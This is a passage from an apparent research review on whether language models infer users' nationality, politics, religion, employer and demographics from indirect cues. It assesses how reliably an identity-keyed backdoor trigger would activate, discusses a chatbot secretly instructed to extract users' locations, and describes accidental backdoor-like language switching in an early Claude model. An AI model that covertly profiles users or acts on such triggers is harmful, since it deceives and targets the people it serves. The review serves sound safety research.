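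When the model guessed an attribute, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. But it guessed only 43% of the attributes, because it often found no evidence. Counting the attributes it left blank, its first guesses recovered 33% of the average profile. The PersonalReddit scores need the same correction because they also leave out attributes, though there the annotators, not the model, chose which ones.

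The attributes did not include country because everyone in the survey lived in the United States. The closest attribute was the region where the person lived, and GPT-5.4 made a guess about it in only one of the 240 conversations. It made a guess for 12.3% of real counselling transcripts, though those guesses could not be checked. Claude was instructed to treat personal information as private, which probably explains much of the difference. Inferring a country should be easier than inferring a region within it, but even the real transcripts rarely contained evidence of where someone lived.

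The model inferred only slightly more from longer conversations. Length accounted for about 4% of the variation in how many attributes it inferred from the synthetic conversations, and about 6% in the real ones. A long conversation about grief may include no local details, while a two-line question about renewing a Nigerian passport gives a strong clue to the user's country. A trigger based on country would therefore activate far more often in some kinds of conversation than in others, even for the same user.

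#### A chatbot that asks

A model can draw out clues through conversation. Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 play a friendly chatbot with secret instructions to find out its user's location, age and sex. Other copies of GPT-4 played the users, with instructions not to reveal this information. In 224 simulated conversations based on 20 profiles, the chatbot worked out the user's location 60.3% of the time.

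A backdoored model could in principle steer a conversation like this before the backdoor activates. But it would then behave oddly with people outside the target group too, which would make the backdoor easier to notice. The experiment is also weak evidence about how real people would respond to such questions, because both sides of the conversation were language models.

### Does removing identifying details help?

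GPT-4 can often infer a user's location even after place names are removed. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through Microsoft Azure's anonymisation tool, which replaced every location, person, organisation, event, date, number and currency it detected with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. Yukhymenko and colleagues found a similar drop on SynthPAI, from 80% to around 50%.

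The tool worked best when users had been most open about themselves. The table shows GPT-4's percentage accuracy on the five attributes the tool was meant to protect, grouped by how hard the annotators found the inference.

| Difficulty for annotators | Original comments | After anonymisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 78.2 | 59.2 |
| 3 | 77.9 | 64.2 |
| 4 | 84.2 | 52.6 |
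| 5 (hardest) | 69.2 | 61.5 |

Level 4 is an exception to the pattern because it often involved facts that annotators had to look up, such as the name of a local event, and the tool could delete those names. At level 5, anonymisation may have changed only one answer, since the percentages match 9 and 8 correct answers out of 13.

A tool that searches for place names to delete misses clues that do not look like personal information. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who walked past "this left shark thing" after their final exams. The phrase refers to a dancer in a shark costume at the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, but the comment names no place, so the tool finds nothing to delete.

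#### People trying to hide their own clues

Users are not good at spotting such clues either. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short comments from SynthPAI, each revealing one of the eight attributes. Participants rated how likely a language model was to infer each attribute. They then learned which attribute the comment revealed and tried to rewrite the comment to stop the model from inferring it.

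On average, participants correctly identified 48% of the revealing comments, compared with 40% expected from random ratings. Location was the easiest attribute to spot, at 67%. The rate for birthplace was close to chance, and participants often thought comments that revealed someone's birthplace showed where they lived now.

Hiding an attribute was difficult even when the rewriter knew what to hide. The table shows how often each kind of rewrite stopped the model from inferring the attribute. The results for Rescriber, a tool designed to remove personal information from messages to chatbots, cover only the 78% of comments in which it detected such information.

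| Who rewrote the comment | Inference blocked (%) |
|---|---|
| Participants | 27.6 |
| ChatGPT, with a simple instruction | 50.0 |
| Rescriber, inserting placeholders | 24.0 |
| Rescriber, using vaguer wording | 12.0 |

One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the "ornate halls" of the Residenz, a palace in Munich. When ChatGPT replaced the name with "a famous palace" and changed nothing else, the model still inferred Munich. A participant hid the location by writing about a "local ghost story spot", calling the monarch a man and dropping the word "ornate". Hiding a location can require removing several details that would each be harmless alone.

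Among the 124 rewrites the researchers examined, paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least successful. It worked 37% of the time, compared with 63% for deleting the clue, 67% for replacing it with something more general and 71% for making it ambiguous. The researchers deliberately sampled similar numbers of successes and failures, so these rates are too high to apply to rewrites in general. The ranking of the strategies is more informative, although only about 14 of the rewrites used ambiguity.

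The participants were editing a stranger's words in a survey about privacy. People might spot clues more easily in their own writing, or might miss them because local things seem ordinary to them. They would be less alert in everyday use, when nobody has just told them what their message reveals.

#### Rewriting with a language model

A language model can anonymize text better if it tests its own work. In the system described in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, one model tries to infer the writer's attributes and explains which words revealed them. Another rewrites those words, and the first model tries again. After three rounds, the accuracy of its inferences across all attributes fell from 66.3% to 45.3%. The system protected writers better than Azure's tool and kept the text more readable. In a study with 50 people, participants consistently preferred its versions.

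Even so, the inferring model was right almost half the time. A full AI rewrite hides a writer's native language more thoroughly than their country, because the clues to native language are largely in the phrasing. Clues to a country are often part of the meaning, which a good rewrite should preserve.

Stronger cleaning methods keep less of the original text. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) studied a different threat, in which an attacker who already knows three facts about a person uses them to find that person's record in a cleaned dataset. They tested the methods on patient descriptions from medical exam questions and on real ChatGPT conversations. After Azure's tool had cleaned the patient descriptions, an attacker could still infer 74% of the information in them. Replacing the records with synthetic ones, written by a model trained on the originals,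 reduced that share to 48%.

Adding differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single record can influence the synthetic ones, gave the best protection. But text quality fell by 36%, and the synthetic patient descriptions were less useful for answering the exam questions than no description. These results concern re-identification and do not show how well the methods would hide a person's country.

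Synthetic data can protect people whose chats a company wants to share, but not someone using a chatbot, who needs an answer to their own question rather than a statistically similar one. That person could run each message through another model before sending it, which would weaken a trigger that relied on passing local references. But if they are asking about Brazilian income tax or a Pakistani university entrance exam, they couldn't remove the clue to the country without also removing what they want to ask about.

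## Can models infer political, religious or organisational affiliation?

Language models can often tell whether someone is a Republican or a Democrat when given plenty of the person's writing and only those two options. There is much less evidence about other countries' parties and about religion, and apparently none about employers. People also mention these affiliations less often than they mention where they live. In the ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella collected, about 1% of messages revealed something about the user's religion, 0.5% about their political views, and 9% about their job or education.

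### Republicans and Democrats online

In *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (2023), Törnberg found that GPT-4 identified a Twitter poster's party from a tweet more reliably than human experts did. The posters were American politicians, who have good reason to sound partisan.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, studied ordinary users of Debate.org and Reddit. From Debate.org, they used 22,265 arguments by 3,511 people who had given their party as Republican or Democratic. Reddit users do not list a party, so the researchers took 1,000 people whose comments were well received on the forum r/Conservative and labelled them Republicans. They labelled 1,000 people from r/democrats as Democrats in the same way. They then collected up to 100 recent comments by each person, excluding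 those from the two forums.

To check the Reddit labels, five of the researchers read 50 comments from the two forums and guessed each writer's side, with an average accuracy of 85%. This shows that popular comments on a partisan forum sound partisan, which is weaker evidence of affiliation than a person's own statement of their party.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B had to label each text "Republican" or "Democratic" and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. A "text" was everything a person wrote in one debate or one Reddit forum. The most successful method classified each person by a majority vote among the texts on which the model was most confident. The table shows GPT-4o's F1, averaged over the two parties. Random guessing would score 0.5.

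| | One text | All of a person's texts |
|---|---|---|
| Debate.org, politics | 0.711 | 0.750 |
| Debate.org, other topics | 0.619 | 0.685 |
| Reddit, politics | 0.776 | 0.829 |
| Reddit, other topics | 0.606 | 0.799 |

A single text about something other than politics is weak evidence of a user's political affiliation. Llama scored 0.520 on such texts from Reddit, barely better than guessing. Inferring affiliation is difficult partly because informal political talk is often sarcastic or ambiguous, as Sucu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse*.

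Combining texts helped most on Reddit, where GPT-4o had about 21 non-political texts per person. The vote that combined them into a final guess used only about 11%. GPT-4o's F1 was above 0.8 on the texts where it was most confident, but it did no better than chance on those where it was least confident. A backdoor that activated only on confident guesses would therefore make fewer mistakes but miss most short conversations.

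The 0.799 in the table differs from the 0.689 that a supplementary table in the same paper gives for the same model, topics and voting method. The score for single texts is 0.606 in both tables, so the difference must come from how many texts the model could combine. The lower figure comes from a test that divided the data into five parts. If the researchers divided it by text, GPT-4o had only about four texts per person in each part, and both figures could be correct.

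### Why tastes reveal a party

On Debate.org, GPT-4o inferred party from arguments on some other topics almost as well as from arguments about politics. It scored 0.742 on religion, 0.698 on science and 0.687 on health. It did worse on sports, music, fashion and films. Lee and colleagues chart the scores for cars and music but give no figures.

The method works because Americans' tastes and vocabulary correlate with their party. On Reddit, Democrats used "EV" and "Rivian" (an electric-car maker) far more than Republicans did when discussing cars, and mentioned Taylor Swift more when discussing music. GPT-4o's confidence was higher for texts containing politically charged words such as "Tesla" than for texts with neutral ones such as "car".

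Word frequency explains only part of the model's accuracy. Supporters of both parties used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally often, yet the model's guesses were also confident and accurate when these words appeared. The model must have used what people said about these subjects, and giving an opinion on abortion comes close to stating one's politics.

Some of the text classed as non-political was plainly political. GPT-4o sorted the Reddit forums into topics using their descriptions, and it put r/MarchAgainstNazis under "society" and r/climateskeptics under "science". Lee and colleagues also tested half of the users after a trained filter removed texts that looked political. GPT-4o scored 0.722 on the remaining Reddit texts, so political content probably explains part of the 0.799 but not all of it. The filter was poor at recognising political texts on Reddit, with an F1 of 0.67,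 and may have left many in.

The timing may have helped too. The researchers selected the Reddit users in September 2024, weeks before a presidential election, when even talk about pop singers may have been unusually political.

### People who support neither party

Lee and colleagues tested only people who had declared a party or were popular on a partisan forum. Many Americans are independents or have little interest in politics, and a model that can only answer "Republican" or "Democratic" will be wrong about all of them.

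Suppose that out of 1,000 users, 300 are Republicans, 300 are Democrats and 400 are neither. A model classifies 80% of each party's members correctly and splits the 400 others evenly between the parties. It labels 500 people Republican, of whom 240 are Republicans, 60 are Democrats and 200 are neither. Only 48% of its Republican labels are correct, compared with 80% in a test that included only Republicans and Democrats.

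Models often decline to infer political leaning when they are allowed to. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, a 2025 study of posts on X, Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 4,916 English posts by political leaning, labelling 53% as unclear or not political and only 1% as centrist. These labels describe the posts rather than the people who wrote them, but they suggest that forcing a model to choose produces many labels it would otherwise withhold. A backdoor could also learn to stay inactive when the evidence is weak. Lee and colleagues had no independents in their data, so it is unknown whether GPT-4o's confidence is lower for them.

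Chatbots can also avoid the question by giving an answer that would suit almost anyone. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) includes two sample replies to a request to infer a user's political views from a conversation. One calls the views "pragmatic and focused on evidence-based decision-making". In the other, the chatbot points out that the user never mentioned politics and declines to guess.

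### Other countries and party systems

Models probably infer political affiliation less accurately where tastes are less closely tied to politics. A liking for Taylor Swift, for example, is unlikely to reveal much about how a German votes. No study covered here measures how much accuracy falls in such cases, and Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to English-language talk in the United States. A system with many parties adds a second problem, because a model may correctly recognise someone as left-wing and still have several parties to choose from.

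The best test outside the United States used broad political orientation instead of party. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 the usernames of 1,384 people on X. The models could look up the accounts and had to classify each person as liberal, moderate or conservative. The people came from a 2018 survey in which 43% of participants lived in the UK and only 18% in the United States.

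Politics was harder to infer than the other attributes tested, which were age, gender and social class. GPT-4o was right more than half the time and o3 less than half. Always answering "moderate" might have beaten both models, because the researchers counted everyone except the "strongly" liberal and "strongly" conservative as moderate. That makes it a tougher baseline than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. GPT-4o was also significantly less accurate for conservatives than for the other two groups. Some people may have changed their views in the seven years between the survey and the test, which would make the models seem less accurate than they were.

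The only figures on actual votes in a multi-party system come from the 212 Indians in Zaman and Garimella's study who also shared their search histories. Llama 3.3 70B predicted whether each had voted in 2024 for the ruling party, the main opposition or another party. Its F1 score, weighted by group size, was 0.52 from ChatGPT histories and 0.46 from Google searches. The researchers do not report how many people chose each party, but if two-thirds had voted for the ruling party, always guessing that party would have scored 0.53. The result is therefore no evidence that the model could infer anyone's vote. The filter for self-descriptions also did not cover political views, so the model may have seen some users state theirs.

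German results look better, but they come from political texts. *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts* (2026) describes 13 classifiers trained to match a text with one or more German parties, the best of which scored 0.84. This score measures how well a classifier recognises a party's ideas when someone expresses them, not whether a model could infer how someone votes from an unrelated request, such as one for a recipe.

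### Religion

Names can reveal a person's religious community in places where families marry within it, such as Lebanon. The evidence that a model can infer religion from a person's writing is much weaker.

Zaman and Garimella asked Llama to classify the same 212 Indians as Hindu, Muslim, Christian or other. Its weighted F1 was 0.71 when it used ChatGPT histories that excluded messages in which users stated their religion. About 80% of Indians are Hindu, and if the same was true of this sample, always answering "Hindu" would also have scored 0.71. The paper again gives neither the size of each group nor a baseline.

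YouTube searches gave a higher score, 0.83. Many were close to open statements of faith, such as *namaz ka tarika* (how to perform Muslim prayers). But Llama also used indirect cues, including whether someone watched Pakistani or Indian dramas and whether they typed in Urdu or Hindi script. Those cues would work less well in Pakistan, where Urdu and Pakistani dramas are familiar to people of every religion.

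A single chatbot conversation reveals even less. In the test by Neplenbroek and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 scored 58.8 on religion, while always choosing the largest group would have scored 59.9. These conversations should have been easier than most, because in 61% of them participants had instructions to discuss their values or something controversial. However, Kimi gave no answer for 530 of the 8,011 conversations. Most of those were on controversial subjects, and some may have been the most revealing. The test did not cover users' political affiliation.

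Models also have default answers for religion. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four models usually chose "Christian" or "unaffiliated" when they had to supply a person's religion. As with default guesses about country, a trigger aimed at Christians would therefore activate too often, while one aimed at a small religious minority might hardly ever activate.

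### Employers, professions and government service

No published study appears to measure how accurately a language model can infer a person's employer, or whether they work for a government, from indirect cues. The nearest evidence concerns occupation, which Staab and colleagues included among their eight attributes. The prompt in *GraphProfiler* also includes occupation, as a "specific role or closest useful role category", but neither study covers which organisation the person works for.

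Knowing a user's occupation is a poor substitute for knowing their employer. A model that recognises a nurse still has to work out which hospital employs her, and a tax specialist may work for the government or a private firm. Some messages, such as a pasted work email with a signature, state the employer directly, so identifying it from them doesn't require inference from indirect cues.

A person's choice of AI tools is another clue to their occupation. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes an attack that identifies the AI agents someone uses from their network traffic, then guesses their type of work. In a test on 49 people who had listed their five most-used custom versions of ChatGPT, the right category was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time. The sample is small, the measure is lenient, and the method does not use anything the person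 wrote.

### Affiliations that a model does not have to guess

A model may have direct information about a user's affiliation rather than having to infer it from indirect cues. The user may state it, or the system prompt (instructions the chatbot's operator places before the conversation) may include it. Some chatbots also save facts about a user and supply them to the model in later conversations, so one remark about party membership can remain available for months.

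Stated opinions are less direct than an open declaration of affiliation but more direct than an indirect cue. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), a simulated user reveals political views over seven turns, and the model then places the user on a scale from 0 to 10. The models treated these views as a general political identity, not just a position on one issue. This is much easier than inferring politics from someone's taste in cars, since the user has already stated their views.

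*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tested ChatGPT with opinions typical of Republican or Democratic voters in its saved memory and custom instructions. ChatGPT adapted its answers to eight questions on other subjects. Without any supplied opinions, its answers were closest to those it gave left-leaning users, so an answer that suits a Democrat does not show that the model has identified the user as one.

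For organisations, what a model is told may matter more than what it can infer. A ministry that installs an open-weight model for its staff may name itself in the system prompt, and a backdoor could respond to that name in every conversation. It would affect everyone using that installation, including contractors and visitors, but miss the same officials when they used another chatbot at home. A user's own claim to work for the government is similarly easy to recognise, and the later section on precision describes a test backdoor that relies on one. Such a trigger does not require the model to infer who people are, but it misses anyone who does not mention their government job and activates for anyone who falsely claims to have one.

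## Do models form a picture of the user when nobody asks?

Language models react internally to hints about who a user is, even when the hint is only a name, a job or a favourite food. But researchers have mostly measured the stereotype attached to the hint, and have seldom checked it against a real person. They have also studied gender, race and social class far more than nationality.

### How a linear probe works

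A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a long list of activations for each token, and each layer reads the list, computes something and adds the result. In OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B, the list has 2,880 numbers. A linear probe tries to read one fact about the user from the list at one layer:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations. Researchers fit the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b to labelled examples, such as messages from users who state their gender. The weights define a direction in activation space along which the score rises. A positive score assigns the user to one group rather than the other.

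Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and training gave the probe weights of 2 and −1, with b at zero. A message with activations of 0.9 and 0.3 would score 1.5, so the probe would assign its author to the first group. A message with activations of 0.1 and 0.8 would score −0.6, so its author would go in the second. After training the probe, the researchers test it on messages left out of training, and repeat the process for each layer to see where the groups separate best.

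This kind of probe gives every message a score, even messages with no hint about the user. It can output "no information" only if the researchers train it with that option.

### From self-descriptions to names

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on explicit self-descriptions and then applied them to indirect cues. They wrote 2,500 messages in which users stated whether they were male or female, Black or white, and rich or poor. Each message also described someone else, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", so the probes had to distinguish the user from other people. They translated a quarter of their prompts into ten other languages. They recorded the activations at the last token of each message and trained one probe per attribute and layer.

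The table shows the layer that worked best in each model and the probes' AUC at that layer. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| | Best layer | AUC across the three attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Magistral 24B (France) | 20 of 40 | 0.995 |
| Qwen3 14B (China) | 33 of 40 | 0.999 |
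| GPT-OSS 20B (United States) | 13 of 24 | 0.990 |
| OLMo 2 1B (United States) | 13 of 16 | 0.921 |

In the three larger models, the AUC was above 0.98 for gender, race and class. These scores show little by themselves, because the messages stated these attributes.

One test used messages such as "My name's Connor, nice to meet you", which don't state the user's gender or race or ask anything about the user. On these messages, Magistral's probes predicted gender from first names with an AUC of 0.989 and race from surnames with an AUC of 0.984. The other three models showed the same pattern.

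This is better evidence than a high score on the self-descriptions. A program that only counted words would have learned from the training messages that "woman" indicates a woman, but nothing about the name Connor, so the link between the name and the gender must come from the model. *How High Is 0.6?* reports a similar contrast for probes that separate true statements from false ones. After training on comparisons of numbers, a classifier that used only wording correctly classified 49% of statements on Spanish vocabulary, while published probes correctly classified 97%.

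Chen and colleagues' probes do not pass this kind of test, because the wording alone could match their scores. When the researchers also applied probes at the end of the user's message, without a question about the user, the wording predicted every attribute better than the probes did.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's name results also have limits. They labeled each name by the group in which census records show it to be more common, not by any person's identity. Black and white Americans share many surnames, so scores this high suggest that the lists contained distinctive ones. The race probe also separated only two groups, so it would place a user named Kim or Patel somewhere between Black and white.

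A high AUC also doesn't determine where to set the cut-off. If every male name scored −3 and every female name −2, the AUC would be perfect, yet a cut-off at zero would put everyone in the same group. A hidden trigger needs a cut-off, and its recall and false-positive rate depend on that choice. This may partly explain why models that separate names so well internally seldom state the group when asked. In Tonneau and colleagues' tests, which allowed the answer "unknown", GPT-5.2 recognised only 9% to 36% of Black users from their names.

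### Stereotypes and facts

A guess based on someone's job can reflect real statistics. Most American nurses are women, so a model that treats every nurse as a woman will usually be right, though wrong about every male nurse. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the gender probe's scores for 50 occupations with the share of women in each, using US labour statistics. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.87 for Qwen, 0.82 for GPT-OSS and 0.79 for Magistral. Scores for social class followed hourly wages less closely, at 0.70 for GPT-OSS, 0.43 for Magistral and 0.40 for Qwen.

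For tastes and possessions, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the models with people's opinions instead. In an earlier survey, 398 Americans had placed 59 items, including foods, sports, clothes and vehicles, on scales of gender, race and class. The researchers took the pairs of items that participants had clearly distinguished and checked whether each model ordered them the same way. GPT-OSS agreed with the participants on about 80% of pairs for gender and race and 68% for class, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement varied widely by topic. On class, the model matched people's views of vehicles 89% of the time but did little better than guessing on music and clothing.

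GPT-OSS ranked foods from beer, hamburgers and steak at the male end to pastry and salad at the female end. It also placed lawyers closer to the male end than carpenters, so its picture of the user does not simply match the American workforce, where women make up a far larger share of lawyers than of carpenters.

The models' gender associations probably reflect how people write. OLMo's training data are public, so the researchers sampled passages about people doing various jobs and sports and had GPT-5 label each person's gender. The share of women in these passages correlated with OLMo's internal gender scores at about 0.8 for both jobs and sports. Such text mixes true statistics with clichés, and the correlation doesn't distinguish between them. The French and Chinese models also reproduced American stereotypes, perhaps because they had learned from much of the same English text.

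### Conversations built from clichés

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) used 14,000 artificial conversations to study how a model's picture of the user develops. In each conversation, a simulated user gave an introduction and then asked for advice six times. In one version the user mentioned neutral things, such as bread. In another the user mentioned things that Americans associate with a particular group, such as miso soup for Asian users or beer for men. The models tested were the open-weight Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

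The researchers trained their probes on the introductions alone and included a "no information" option. At several points in each conversation, they added a sentence such as "I think the race of this user is" and applied the probe there. The user had not asked for a guess, but the added sentence prompted the model to make one. This method therefore gives weaker evidence of spontaneous inference than that of Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who read the activations at the end of the user's own message.

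The probe for Gemma classified the user as Asian in 7.4% of neutral conversations and 98.8% of those with stereotypically Asian content. For Llama, the share rose from zero to 24.6%. The probes and the probabilities of each group's name as the next word both showed shifts for some groups in all three models.

When the user asked "What is my race?" or an equivalent question about another attribute, no model named the stereotyped group more than 2% of the time. Less direct requests revealed more. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, the user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", and it described Korean street food and K-pop. An auditor who only asked the model to name the user's race would have missed this association.

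The 98.8% does not measure accuracy, because the conversations had no real users. A Norwegian who liked miso soup would have produced the same result. The probes may also have become less reliable as conversations moved away from the kind of short introductions used to train them. During neutral conversations, Llama's and Gemma's age probes drifted towards "child", and the outputs of Gemma's other probes became increasingly random.

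#### When the user has stated another identity

In another set of conversations, users stated their group in the introduction and then mentioned things associated with a different group. Without such conflicts, the models mostly retained the stated group. Llama's probes stayed above 90% accuracy to the end of the conversation, but OLMo's fell to 67% for age.

When stereotyped cues conflicted with what users said about themselves, Gemma often went by the stereotype. It did so consistently for white and non-binary users, and for users whose interests were stereotypically Asian or Hispanic. In these cases, the probe chose the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations and the stated group in 24% to 39%. Llama mostly went by what users said, except on gender, where its probe was wrong up to 38.6% of the time. When users asked for advice or stories in which gender mattered, the conflicting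 cues also led Gemma to mention the stereotyped gender in an additional 8% to 26% of its replies.

The users stated their identity before the misleading cues appeared, so the experiment shows that later hints can override an earlier statement. It did not test whether a model keeps a wrong guess after the user corrects it. Even the tested order would cause errors for a hidden trigger, because a user who had said they were not in the target group could still activate the behaviour a few messages later.

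Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried to correct the models by pushing them towards the user's stated group. They did this by adding a multiple of the probe's weights for that group to the models' activations. Afterwards, the stated group was the most probable one in more than 77% of conversations for every model, and in every conversation for many groups. When the multiple was too large, the models answered with only the group's name.

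The correction failed when users had stated no identity and the researchers pushed the model towards "no information", and answers to the less direct questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. The method could replace one identity with another that the researchers already knew to be right, but it could not stop the model from inferring an identity.

### Guesses about the authors of neutral questions

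Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, gave 18 models 212 questions that contained no sign of who had written them, such as "How do I improve my credit score?" They asked each model to infer the writer's gender, race, social class and education, and whether the writer lived in a town or the countryside. For each attribute, a model could choose one of two values or decline to answer. The prompt requested these guesses, so the models did not make them unasked.

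GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Models that guessed race nearly always chose white. Given a question about what to know before a cruise, one model described the person who wrote it as a white, urban, well-educated woman with a high income. Its stated reasons were that women plan ahead for holidays and that white people take more cruises.

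The models differed in which gender they assumed by default. GPT-4.1 mini labelled 157 of the authors male and 53 female, while Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 57 male and 82 female. Both read the same questions, so the difference must come from the models rather than from evidence about the authors.

Bayes' rule shows why such an answer can be a bare stereotype:

P(group | question) = P(question | group) × P(group) ÷ P(question)

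When every group is equally likely to ask a question, the probability that the person asking belongs to a given group is that group's share of all users. If 70% of a chatbot's users are white, and 3% of white users ask about cruises compared with 2% of everyone else, the probability that someone asking about a cruise is white rises only from 70% to 78%. A model that answers "white" every time would misclassify every non-white user who asks, a false-positive rate of 100%.

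Panda and colleagues found that telling models to abstain removed almost all guesses about race and gender, although some models still guessed education. How often a model guesses therefore depends heavily on its instructions. A refusal to guess is poor evidence that a model has no internal picture of the user, as Gemma's silence about race showed.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

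A probe can recover information that the model does not use when it writes an answer. *It's How You Ask* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 3B on requests signed with a man's or a woman's name. A probe recovered the name's gender with a score of 0.717, where chance was about 0.5, but the name had no effect on the model's answers. The style of the request did affect the answers, and a probe recovered the style with a score of 0.988.

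The 0.717 is far below Magistral's 0.989 for first names, perhaps because the probe averaged over the whole request, of which the signature is a small part, while Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's messages contained little besides the name. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) argues that a probe's performance depends not only on the model but also on the number of examples and how many of them contain evidence about the user's group. Scores from messages that all contain a cue will therefore be higher than scores from ordinary chats, most of which contain none.

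To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answers change. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked models to guess whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria. As they added increasing amounts of the race direction to the activations, the models' answers switched from one country to the other. This shows that the direction can influence an answer, but the researchers asked for the guess themselves, and they may have changed the activations more than a name would.

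Removing a signal that real cues have produced is a better test. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the user gave hints about race, gender or age. The more the hints changed a model's activations, the more they changed its film recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. The correlation alone is weak evidence that the models used the hinted information, because any larger internal change would tend to alter the output more. But for some models and attributes, removing the direction associated with a cue reduced the cue's effect, so those models were using at least some of the information.

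Hints that the user was white caused no significant change in any of the five models. This fits the *DAIQ* result, since the hints add no information if a model already treats the user as white. The hints may also have been too weak to have an effect.

A probe's label can also be misleading. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, trained race probes on hospital notes, some of which implied a patient's race only through language or country of origin. For those notes, the "white" direction in all three models pointed to words such as "Russia" and "Moscow". The probe had apparently learned to recognise Russians, who are a small minority of white patients in the United States. Reversing the activity of neurons associated with race changed some of the models' biased predictions but left much of the bias in place, so the bias does not come only from a few neurons.

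### Nationality

*Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (Jackson, Li and Edelstein, April 2026) reports the most impressive score for nationality. Its probe distinguished British from Chinese with 96.8% accuracy at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. The model's instructions were to write introductions to academic articles as a British or Chinese researcher or student. The prompt therefore stated the nationality, which belonged to the model's role and not to a user. The model only had to retain this instruction while it wrote, so the score does not measure inference from cues.

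Jackson and colleagues applied the probe to the generated text rather than the prompt, and compared it with a classifier that used only the words of that text. They took the gap between the probe's score and the word classifier's 37.1% as evidence that the activations contained more information than the wording did. But 37.1% is suspiciously low, since guessing would score 50%. This is probably because every topic appeared equally often with each nationality. When the researchers held out a British text for testing, the remaining texts on its topic were more often Chinese, which pushed the word classifier towards the wrong answer. The researchers also note that their probe does not show that the model used the information.

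There is very little direct evidence on whether models infer nationality from hints. In *Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences in Qwen2.5-7B with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Potes Velasco, Pérez Ladino and colleagues (2026) used a tool in which one copy of the model describes activations in words and another tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. They tested ten prompts that each contained one subtle Colombian cue, reading the activations at four points. Colombia appeared in the descriptions for at most two of the ten prompts at any one of these points, and never for prompts without a cue. Spain, Turkey or Canada sometimes appeared instead.

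The tool can also mislead. The Alignment Forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a version first trained on implausible descriptions. That version reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

Researchers at Anthropic had stronger evidence because they could check the tool's descriptions against a model's behaviour and training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined one such conversation and found that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker before the user mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In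 five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions of the model's activations referred to that language long before the model switched to it.

The cause was faulty training data. Some examples paired an English translation of a foreign-language message with a reply in the original language, so the model learned to look for signs of the user's "real" language and answer in it. The result resembled an identity-keyed backdoor, because training had accidentally tied a behaviour to a native language that the user never stated. The model often settled on a language before the message contained any plausible clue to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report how often it was right.

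## Do different cues to the same identity change a model's answers in the same way?

Different cues to the same identity often change a model's answers in different ways, sometimes in opposite directions. Most of the evidence concerns race, gender and age rather than nationality.

### Advice after real conversations

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether a person's earlier messages affect the advice a model gives next. They used the same 8,011 real conversations as Neplenbroek and colleagues, from 1,396 people who had described themselves in a survey. After each conversation, they added one of about 530 questions on medicine, legal rights, US government benefits, politically charged facts or starting salaries. One was whether someone with a two-day headache should see a doctor. Each model received the same questions after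 every conversation, so differences in its answers had to come from the conversations.

The researchers tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, checking for each question whether the answers differed significantly between groups of users. In some subject areas, the answers to more than half of the questions differed between Black and white users, or between women and men, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The answers also varied with users' religion and with the continents where they were born and lived, but the study did not test individual nationalities.

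The differences were common but small. The largest average salary gap was just over $400 a year. For yes/no questions, the charted effects of gender and ethnicity are mostly below about 0.1 in log-odds, enough to move a 50% probability by at most 2.5 percentage points. Each question had thousands of conversations, so a statistical test can detect very small effects. For the medical and legal questions, Kearney and colleagues also chose the versions on which each model was least certain, which makes its answers easier to shift.

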